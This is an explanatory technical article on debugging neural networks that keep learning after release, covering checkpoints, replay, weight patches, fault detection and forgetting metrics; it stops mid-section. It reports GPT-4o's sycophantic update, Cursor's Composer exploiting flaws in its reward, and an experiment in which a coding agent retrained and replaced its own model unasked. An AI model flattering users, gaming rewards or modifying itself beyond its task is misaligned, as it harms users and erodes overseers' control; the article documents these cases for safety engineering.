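# Debugging neural networks whose weights keep changing: the tools needed to validate a learning system

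## Continually learning models and why one-time validation lapses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network does something useful, such as continuing a text or labelling an image. Developers then usually stop training, test the network and put it into service. Most methods for checking a network rely on the weights staying fixed afterwards. Continual learning goes on after release, and if it changes the weights, the network that answers a question six months later is no longer the one that passed the tests. Debugging such a model means working out what changed and why, deciding whether the change did harm, and being able to undo it.

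### Weights, activations and the training step

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are the network's activations. Each input produces new activations, but the weights change only during training. A language model takes text as input, and its last layer gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

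Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For each weight, the training software works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and a training step moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.500, its slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.480. Real training software refines this rule, mostly by rescaling each slope according to its recent history, but the basic calculation is the same. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

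Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model. It can change all the weights, which takes a lot of compute and memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The basic update rule does not protect what a network learned from earlier data. The gradient comes from the current batch of examples, and any weight that can reduce the loss on them will move, even if earlier abilities depend on it. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Loss of plasticity is a separate problem in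 which a network gets worse at learning anything new after a great deal of training.

People disagree about how bad forgetting still is. Transformer describes it as just as inevitable in large language models as it was in toy models. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan calls it less of an issue now because large models have more capacity, LoRA limits the damage, and developers can mix old data with new.

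Some measurements exist. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, through three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. After each stage the researchers tested it on all three. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) writes R<sub>i,j</sub> for the accuracy on task j after stage i, and defines backward transfer over K stages as

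BWT = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub>), summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

That is the average change on each earlier task between the moment the model finished learning it and the end of the sequence. A negative value means forgetting. Of the eight methods compared, only one, a form of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. It trains the model on new material while pulling its outputs towards those of its previous version. So forgetting looks manageable with the right method, though a product would probably have to learn more than three tasks. The worst forgetting came from GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt and never changes the weights. It gained almost 40% on the financial questions and lost nearly all of that gain at the next stage.

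### What changes: the context, an external store or the weights

GEPA could forget without any weights changing because a system can also learn outside its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts continual learning into three levels according to which part of the system changes.

In-context learning happens within one session. A coding agent tries a fix, reads the error message and tries something else. The error message stays in the agent's context (the text the model takes as input) only until the session ends.

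Storage-based learning adds a memory outside the network, which the system can write to and read from in later sessions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with the memory system their company makes. Their agent, whose model weights stayed fixed, handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each. After every attempt it could write down a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The control was the same agent with access to all the policy documents but no memory. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate reached 1.6 times the control's. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, the rate was 2.6 times the control's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks the control never solved.

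Parameter-based learning changes the weights themselves, and the change persists across sessions.

The case for changing a model's weights, rather than only giving it notes, is real but smaller than the enthusiasm for it might suggest. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on equal terms, with a 9-billion-weight model and 109 tasks from four environments, such as one code repository or one database. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning and 49.4% with transcripts of its earlier attempts replayed in its context. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning, which makes actions with higher rewards more likely, raised this only slightly, to 51.6%. But the updates also partly restored inspection and verification of the current task, which agents relying on transcripts alone had started to skip. Context also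 has a limited size and takes computation each time the model reads it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that reinforcement learning on the weights was the most effective way to replace outdated facts.

The weights are by far the hardest of the three to debug. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. From here on, "continual learning" means learning that changes the weights, unless otherwise noted.

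### Fixed versions and fast cycles in late 2026

Frontier models, the most capable models from the large laboratories, still ship as fixed versions. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking things up in a separate database. Developers collect feedback and train new versions, but they do this separately from the model in use and release the result as a distinct update. The closest thing to an exception is xAI's Grok 4.2, which Elon Musk promised would improve every week. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, infers from this promise that xAI uses some form of continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but weekly releases of separately trained versions would fit the promise equally well.

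Research is moving faster than the products. On October 27, 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a "sleep" method, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into new weights that change more slowly. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the method keeps a fixed architecture and follows training rules that people set.

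In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. With the training tools switched off, the model edited its weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), eight sessions produced three edits and five withdrawals. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

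Some companies already retrain their models on a schedule. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets clients connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on the model's performance and retrain it automatically. Trajectory's customers include the legal-AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia. The best-documented example is the coding editor Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

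Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can then give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

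0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Training then raises the probability of actions that earned a positive reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a negative one. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted the ones it made 28% more often.

The company releases new models quickly because the formula for this kind of update gives the right gradient only if the actions come from the model being trained. Once the weights have changed, the existing data belongs to an older model, and the company has to deploy the new one to users to get fresh data. For Tab, deploying the model and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

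By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same idea to Composer, its larger coding agent, in a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe it as follows:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens, and Cursor's data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
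2. The training system calculates from those rewards how to adjust all the weights, and makes the adjustment.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, which then starts to produce data for the next round.

In a test that split users between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can release updates several times a day may hope to add to them quickly. Step 3 makes the cycle more careful than learning directly from each conversation, because every candidate (the updated version) has to pass some tests before it replaces the incumbent (the version in service). However, those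 tests have to fit inside five hours, and Composer still learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

### Why a release test lapses

Static validation means testing one checkpoint and treating the results as true of the system in use. It works as long as the system still has the same weights as the checkpoint. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification rather than the computing time. A released model has a benchmark report, a safety review, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights.

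After an update, the old results may well still hold, but relying on them means assuming that the update left the tested behaviour alone. A small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. In a blog post of November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. According to The Rio Times, the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. That edit was a deliberate repair, and random changes of the same size would probably do far less, but the result rules out using the number of changed weights as a measure of safety.

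Continual learning can change a model's safety training as well as its other behavior, because its tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its coding skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that complying pleases users, and it gradually becomes less likely to refuse, even though nobody has attacked it.

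The scenario is hypothetical, but ordinary fine-tuning has produced milder versions of it. Chan cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. In another example from the same talk, fine-tuning on a small amount of web text turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw text predictor.

Repeating every test after every update would keep the validation current, but it takes too many resources. Red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour, takes people and time, while a five-hour cycle can produce more than thirty versions a week. Tablan and colleagues list the fresh round of evaluation and safety checks among the reasons many organisations avoid weight updates altogether. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running deployed language models safely, recommends updating weights less often than memory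 and accompanying each weight update with regression tests. This is sensible where possible, but it conflicts with methods like Cursor's, which need fresh data from the newest version.

A model that learns from all its inputs also learns from constant testing, and may get better at passing the tests without getting safer. Evaluators can avoid this by switching learning off during tests, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend in their plan for testing how a learning system is likely to change.

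### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A full round of tests can also miss a serious fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

GPT-4o changed through a separate update, not by learning from users as it talked to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update went through the company's normal review. It did well on offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to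 launch the update because of the good test results.

As far as OpenAI could tell, the cause was several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Testing each change separately could not have shown what they would do together. The trial with users had much the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what people liked in the moment.

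OpenAI monitored the early signs for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI recovered quickly because it could restore a known previous version. If the model had been changing every few hours, it would have been harder to tell which earlier version was the last good one.

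### What a debugger does, and what corresponds to it in a network

Programmers use debuggers to stop a running program, inspect it and trace an error to its source. They use other tools to store old versions and rerun tests after each change. Each of these tasks has some counterpart in a neural network.

| Function | In ordinary software | In a network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Log what the program did and keep every version of the code | Log each update with its data and settings, and save checkpoints |
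| Pause | Stop at a chosen line | Suspend learning, or halt the computation at a chosen layer |
| Inspect | Read the variables | Read the activations and work out which concepts they represent |
| Compare | List the lines that differ between two versions | Find differences in behaviour or internal structure between two checkpoints |
| Trace | Follow a wrong value back to the instruction that produced it | Follow a changed behaviour back to the training examples behind it |
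| Test | Rerun old tests after each change | Run candidate and incumbent on the same inputs, including ones the update should not affect |
| Revert | Restore the earlier code | Reload an earlier checkpoint, losing whatever the model has learned since |

Pausing a network is easier than pausing many programs, and anyone who has the weights can read every number. The analogy with ordinary debugging fails when someone tries to interpret those numbers. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), from a software-engineering laboratory, observes that a conventional program fails at a line someone can point to, whereas the cause of a network's error is spread across its weights. The code that runs the network may be correct even when the network's answers are wrong.

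Symptoms are also a poor guide to what is wrong. A model may stop improving during training because the learning rate is badly set, a layer no longer passes on any signal, the data is on the wrong scale or the loss does not match the task. These problems can look alike, and they can also look like a healthy model working on something hard. In a case like GPT-4o, there is no crash or stalled training curve to notice, so somebody has to decide that the behaviour is a fault.

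Checkpoints are also hard to compare. A colleague can read a three-line change to a program in a minute, but two checkpoints on either side of a full training step may differ in nearly every weight, mostly by tiny amounts, and a reader can learn nothing from the list of differences alone.

GPT-6 Astra's repair of the small model is the best evidence that this barrier may not be permanent. Astra also worked out, from the weights alone, that another network had learned to play the video game Pong. But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that Astra was thousands of times larger than the models it examined, and that the small language model's bug was already known. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training had included similar earlier experiments by people.

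## Recording weight changes so that any state can be replayed

OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back because it still had the old weights. A saved copy is enough to restore an earlier version. Finding out why a later version went wrong often takes more than a saved copy, because an engineer may need to rerun the training between the two versions, perhaps without one batch of data.

### What a training step depends on

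A training step is a calculation, so the same inputs should give the same new weights. Some of those inputs are easy to forget.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The weights before the step | The replay has no starting point |
| The optimizer state | The same gradient moves the weights by different amounts |
| The data and its order | Nobody can recompute the gradient or look for the examples behind a fault |
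| The random seeds | Shuffling and sampling come out differently |
| The code and settings | A changed filter or learning rate can pass for an effect of the data |
| The hardware, software versions and number of processors | Sums round differently in their last digits |
| The model's outputs and their rewards, in reinforcement learning | Nobody can tell which behaviour the step encouraged |

The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the most common one, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average slope, and v, the average squared slope. Leaving out some small corrections, it moves the weight by

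learning rate × m / √v.

Adam multiplies the learning rate by m/√v, so if m is 0.1 and v is 1, it moves the weight by a tenth of the learning rate. If the operator saved only the weights, a restarted Adam computes m and v from the latest slope alone. The ratio then becomes 1 in size, and the weight moves ten times as far. Training usually recovers, but it no longer follows the original path.

Data order is also hard to preserve. Training software normally divides the data among many GPUs (parallel processors), so a run that restarts on a different number of GPUs processes the examples in a different order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of all the text before dividing it. To resume a run, their software needs a small record of the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random number generator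 and any text left over from the last batch. They also compute each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, because different processors produce different random numbers from the same seed.

When a system learns from users, engineers have to record its outputs and the users' reactions at the time, because they can't collect the same reactions again later. Cursor's rewards, for example, come from people's reactions to a checkpoint that it replaces within hours. Keeping the raw reactions as well as the final rewards lets engineers recalculate the rewards if the formula turns out to be faulty. If a user later has their data deleted, an exact replay of the steps that used it may become impossible.

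### Full copies, patches and adapters

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Saving a full copy every five hours takes 672 GB a day, or about 245 TB a year.

Those copies can run but cannot resume training exactly. Training usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, which takes four bytes per weight, and Adam's two averages, which take four bytes per weight each. With the 16-bit copy, the total is 14 bytes per weight, or 980 GB per save and about 1.7 petabytes a year. Real systems vary. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reports 923 GB for the resumable state and about 225 GB for the 16-bit weights, a ratio of about four. Resuming from such a save reproduced the next step of the live run. Each save took about 70 seconds because it went to a disk inside the training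 machine, and it would be lost if that machine were replaced.

Storing only the differences takes far less space, at least for reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one step to the next, even though nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient. The format they studied, bfloat16, is so coarse that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. With a typical step of 0.000003, the 32-bit master copy would have to move in the same direction for about 650 steps before the 16-bit copy changed. A patch listing only the changed values took 140 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full checkpoint, and reproduced the checkpoint exactly.

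In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured changes of 0.6–1.2% per step in six open models. They warn against storing a patch as an arithmetic difference, because adding the difference to the old value can round to something other than the new value. A patch should instead contain the new value or the bits to flip. Each patch can be applied only to the version it was made from, so one damaged patch corrupts every later version until the next full copy.

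The savings shrink when checkpoints are further apart. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) losslessly compressed successive checkpoints from ordinary pretraining to between 33% and 79% of full size. The best result came from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training, when each step changes little. The method stores the lowest bits of each change uncompressed because they look almost random. These bits made up about a quarter of the compressed data in the best case and 82% in the worst. The method has not been tested on optimizer state, whose 32-bit values change at nearly every step, so patches will probably save much less on a resumable state than on the 16-bit weights.

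LoRA adapters avoid the problem by leaving the original model's weights unchanged. At the ratio in the earlier example (rank 32 and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096), an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.2 GB, and its optimizer state is small too. Each adapter depends only on the fixed base model, so a damaged one does not affect the others, and the operator can remove it to restore the base model exactly. But this works only if LoRA can learn what the product needs. Cursor updates all of Composer's weights instead.

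| What the operator keeps every five hours | Per save | Per year | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 245 TB | Run any version |
| Full resumable state | 980 GB | 1.7 PB | Run any version or continue its training |
| Exact 16-bit patches, at 1% of full size | 1.4 GB | 2.5 TB | Run any version if all the patches before it are intact |
| 16-bit LoRA adapters | 2.2 GB | 3.8 TB | Run any version on top of the base model |

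The patch row assumes one training step per save, and more steps between saves would make each patch larger. A sensible compromise is to keep a patch for every version and a resumable state once a week, which adds about 51 TB a year. Engineers can then recompute any state in between from the logs, but only if the replay gives the same result as the original run.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

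Computers store most weights and activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> leaves 10<sup>20</sup>, so (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> equals 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) equals 0.1. A network adds long lists of numbers in every layer, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

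Language models give varying answers mainly because the load on the server varies, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025. People had often blamed the GPU's many cores, which may finish their work in a different order each time. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list of numbers alone. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) may split a list among several cores and combine their subtotals. Splitting a list can change how its sum is rounded, and so change a user's answer.

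The laboratory gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This matters for testing updates, because a model's answers can vary even when its weights and the prompt stay the same.

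Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower, though. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel. (Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones.) According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the slowdown to about 34%.

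By November 2026, the slowdown from deterministic execution had nearly disappeared in some cases. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software chooses among them according to the batch. Their system finds the few batch-dependent values that determine this choice and sets them to constants before deployment. It took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. The constants need tuning to the expected traffic, and the system can take about four times as long if they are tuned for the wrong kind.

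Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results when the number of GPUs that share a model changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies this source of variation and offers kernels that remove it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reached identical results with ordinary kernels by using the same GPU type, software versions, number format and split of the model across GPUs each time. This suggests that developers could debug without special kernels by logging which requests shared a batch and rerunning the whole batch.

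### Making training repeatable

When the software calculates gradients for attention during training, many cores add their contributions to the same number in memory, in whatever order they finish. Forcing a fixed order makes some cores wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%, and recovers some of the lost speed by scheduling the work better. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

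*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's model family, describes another solution. Each core adds into its own area of memory, and a final step combines the areas in a fixed order. DeepSeek uses deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, later training and inference, so when the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the run with extra measurements and see the same jump. Without such kernels, fixing the seed is not enough to reproduce a run. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains language models with binary weights, seeded reruns of stable runs differed in loss by up to about 0.02, and rounding could decide whether a less protected run stalled.

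Reinforcement learning also needs the serving and training software to compute the same probabilities. Even with identical weights, the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update formula then treats the data as if it came from another model. Thinking Machines Lab saw the reward collapse partway through a run for this reason. A statistical correction prevented the collapse, and so did making the two calculations identical to the last bit. Detent also makes them identical, and adds about 3% to the time needed to generate each token.

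All of these methods assume that the replay uses similar hardware. Donaghy and colleagues removed that assumption too. Their training of Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, is the strongest example so far of a replayable run. They fixed the order of every sum and forced different processors to round in the same way, so anyone can take a published checkpoint and rerun a step on one ordinary computer, even though the original run used 48 GPUs. This made training about five times slower than with optimized standard software. Open-1B was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower on benchmarks.

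That seems like too much overhead for a five-hour product cycle. Repeatability on the company's own machines should be enough for internal debugging, and it adds far less overhead. The stricter kind is useful mainly when an outsider has to check the record without trusting the company's hardware.

### Tools that keep the history

Flor, an early tool for looking back through a model's history, records a training run and replays parts of it. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many versions under the name FlorDB. In the paper's example, an invented engineer named Alice retrains a self-driving car's vision model about twice a month. The model's overall accuracy score stays near 0.70, but a colleague notices that it has begun to miss pedestrians. Nobody had measured its accuracy on pedestrians separately.

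Alice adds one line to her current code to compute a pedestrian score. FlorDB fetches the code of each past version from Git, inserts the new line, loads the saved checkpoints and fills in the missing scores without retraining. The scores show that pedestrian performance fell from about 0.52 in June to 0.24 in late August. Alice can now find the last good version and choose a threshold for future alerts. The best reason to keep checkpoints is that they let operators measure new things about old versions, because operators rarely know in advance which behaviour will go wrong.

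With Git's usual extension for large files, changing one weight means storing the whole checkpoint again. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) is a version of Git that tracks each weight matrix separately. It stores only the matrices that changed, as full copies, lists of changed values or low-rank updates, and can merge changes from different contributors. Its comparison shows which matrices differ, which is useful after a small targeted edit but not after a full training step that changes all of them. *AuroraRL* (2026) tracks changes to individual values and uses the same exact patches to store checkpoints, track versions and send new weights to the machines that run the model.

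Everyday practice is often simpler. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four researchers and found that some relied mostly on print statements, hand-made logs and small tests. Four people are too few to represent the field. However, even a careful study can fall well short of full replay. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) fixed the versions of 129 software packages, fingerprinted the data and recorded the random seeds. It does not claim that a rerun would match bit for bit, and it uses three runs per configuration to check that its results are consistent.

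### Checking which weights are in service

A history of weight changes helps only if it includes the model that users actually get, which an agent may have replaced. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model behind both the application and the agent itself, although nobody had asked it to change the model. Irregular also showed that such changes can remove learned refusals or leave sensitive information in the weights, and that they reach every service that shares the model. The company recommends controls on whether an agent may modify a model at all, and on who evaluates and approves the result.

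A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash. For each update, the operator can record the hashes of the parent weights, the data, the code and the resulting weights, so that any version can be traced back to the original model. The serving software then loads only weights whose hash is on an approved list. This would stop an unapproved replacement, provided that the agent cannot edit the list or the software that checks it.

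Comparing hashes shows whether weights differ, but not whether the difference is harmful, harmless or only due to rounding. If an auditor replays a training step and gets a different hash, the cause could be tampering or just numbers being added in a different order. Proof by replay therefore needs deterministic training. To allow such proof, Open-1B's developers publish a hash for every step, which added about six seconds to each one.

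Some weight changes do not come from a training step, so there are no data or seeds from which to replay them. GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model by editing its weights directly, and according to Hindustan Times, it also wrote the weights of a model that plays the board game Go. For such changes, the operator has to save the exact patch and the instructions that led to it.

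## Finding faults in the training process

Saved checkpoints and logs let an engineer return to any point in a model's training, but somebody first has to notice that the training went wrong. Most teams watch the loss, which normally falls as a model learns but can also fall while the software trains the wrong model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to check the training of newly released models. Across five models and three training frameworks, the system found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with no error message and a falling loss.

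### Faults in code, numerics, data and reward

| Where the fault lies | What may reveal it | What that signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A crash, or a loss that never falls | Faults in a few layers, because the rest of the network keeps learning |
| Numerics | A sudden jump in the loss, or values that are infinite or undefined | Small updates that disappear in rounding |
| Data | A high loss on separate, trusted examples | Errors that also affect the trusted examples, such as wrong formatting |
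| Reward | Counts of what the model does, such as edits per request | Any behaviour that nobody thought to count |

A code fault often affects only part of the network. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was split across eight GPUs, the training framework summed one gradient across the GPUs twice, so one group of weights received eight times its proper gradient. The other weights trained normally.

The rounding that makes weight patches so small can also harm training. Some memory-saving settings drop the 32-bit master copy of the weights, so small updates disappear instead of adding up. In one such run, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old value, but the loss looked normal.

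One data fault was in the software for GLM-5.3-Flash, which omitted the token that ends a reply from the list that the model learns from. As a result, the model got no training in when to stop.

Faults in saving and loading matter more when a company retrains on a schedule, because every cycle gives them another chance to occur. In one case, the optimizer lost its step count after a restart, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. In another case, the software swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shape. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell as it would in a healthy run. Anyone who knew the correct starting value could have seen the fault at once.

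### Loss, gradients, updates and inactive units

Engineers usually plot the loss on the training data next to the loss on held-out examples. If the training loss falls while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising. In a product that learns from its users, the training loss can also change because users' requests have become easier or harder. Using a fixed set of held-out examples removes that ambiguity, but the set gradually stops resembling what users ask.

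The gradient norm condenses many slopes into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. It is most useful when calculated separately for each layer. Training software calculates slopes backwards from the loss, multiplying the signal at each layer by that layer's weights and by the slope of its non-linear function.

Take ten layers with one unit each, weights of 1 and the same input to every layer. The units use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most 0.25. Even at this maximum, each step back through the network divides the gradient by four. If the gradient is 0.1 at layer 10, then at layer 1 it is

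0.1 × 0.25<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.0000004.

Under the basic training rule, the first layer needs about 260,000 steps to move as far as the last layer moves in one. Engineers call this a vanishing gradient. The gradient norm for the whole network is about 0.103 whether or not the first layer learns anything, and the loss can still fall because the later layers are learning. With weights of 8, the gradient would double at each layer and reach about 51 at layer 1. Modern networks largely avoid both problems with shortcut connections and layers that rescale the activations.

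The update-to-weight ratio is the size of a step divided by the size of the weights it changes. A common rule of thumb for training from scratch is about 0.001, but fine-tuning uses much smaller steps. The typical reinforcement-learning step in the last section, 0.000003 for a weight of 0.5, gives a ratio of 0.000006. Engineers should calculate the ratio from the stored weights before and after the step, because the intended update would have looked fine in the run where 92% of the changes disappeared.

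With Adam, a layer can also have a normal update ratio when its gradient norm is close to zero. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so a steady gradient of 0.0000004 moves a weight about as far as a steady gradient of 0.1. When the gradient is that small, the updates may mostly follow noise.

Inactive units are easiest to count in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Engineers run a few thousand varied examples through the network and count the units that output zero every time. Many language models use smoother functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the count depends on an arbitrary threshold. A unit may also look inactive only because the sample lacked the rare inputs that activate it.

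### Measuring forgetting and loss of plasticity

A model can do well on all these instruments while it forgets old abilities, because they mostly describe its training on current data. Measuring forgetting takes the table of accuracies behind backward transfer. For loss of plasticity, the table needs one more row, the accuracy that a fresh copy of the original model reaches after training on each task alone. The percentages here are invented:

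| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 80 | | | |
| After training on B | 74 | 78 | | |
| After training on C | 70 | 75 | 71 | |
| After training on D | 69 | 72 | 70 | 63 |
| Fresh copy, trained on that task alone | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 |

By the end, the model has lost 11 points on A, 6 on B and 1 on C, so its backward transfer is −6. The gap between its accuracy just after learning each task and the fresh copy's accuracy on that task measures its loss of plasticity. This gap grows from 0 points on A to 1, 7 and 16 on B, C and D.

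Backward transfer alone would be misleading here, because the model learned less each time and so had less to lose. The loss in the stage right after learning a task fell from 6 points on A to 3 on B and 1 on C, which can make forgetting seem to be improving. A model that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of zero. The fresh copy rules out the explanation that D is a harder task, as long as it gets the same data, the same number of steps and an equally well-chosen learning rate.

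A product like Composer receives a changing mixture of requests rather than a series of separate tasks. Its operator could test every checkpoint on a fixed set of questions for each old ability, with learning switched off. To measure plasticity, the operator could copy the current checkpoint once a week, train the copy on a standard unfamiliar task, count the steps it needs to reach a set accuracy, and then delete it. A rising count would suggest that the model is losing its ability to learn. Inactive units and very large weights often accompany loss of plasticity and take much less computation to track, but they are indirect evidence.

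### Learning rules from healthy runs

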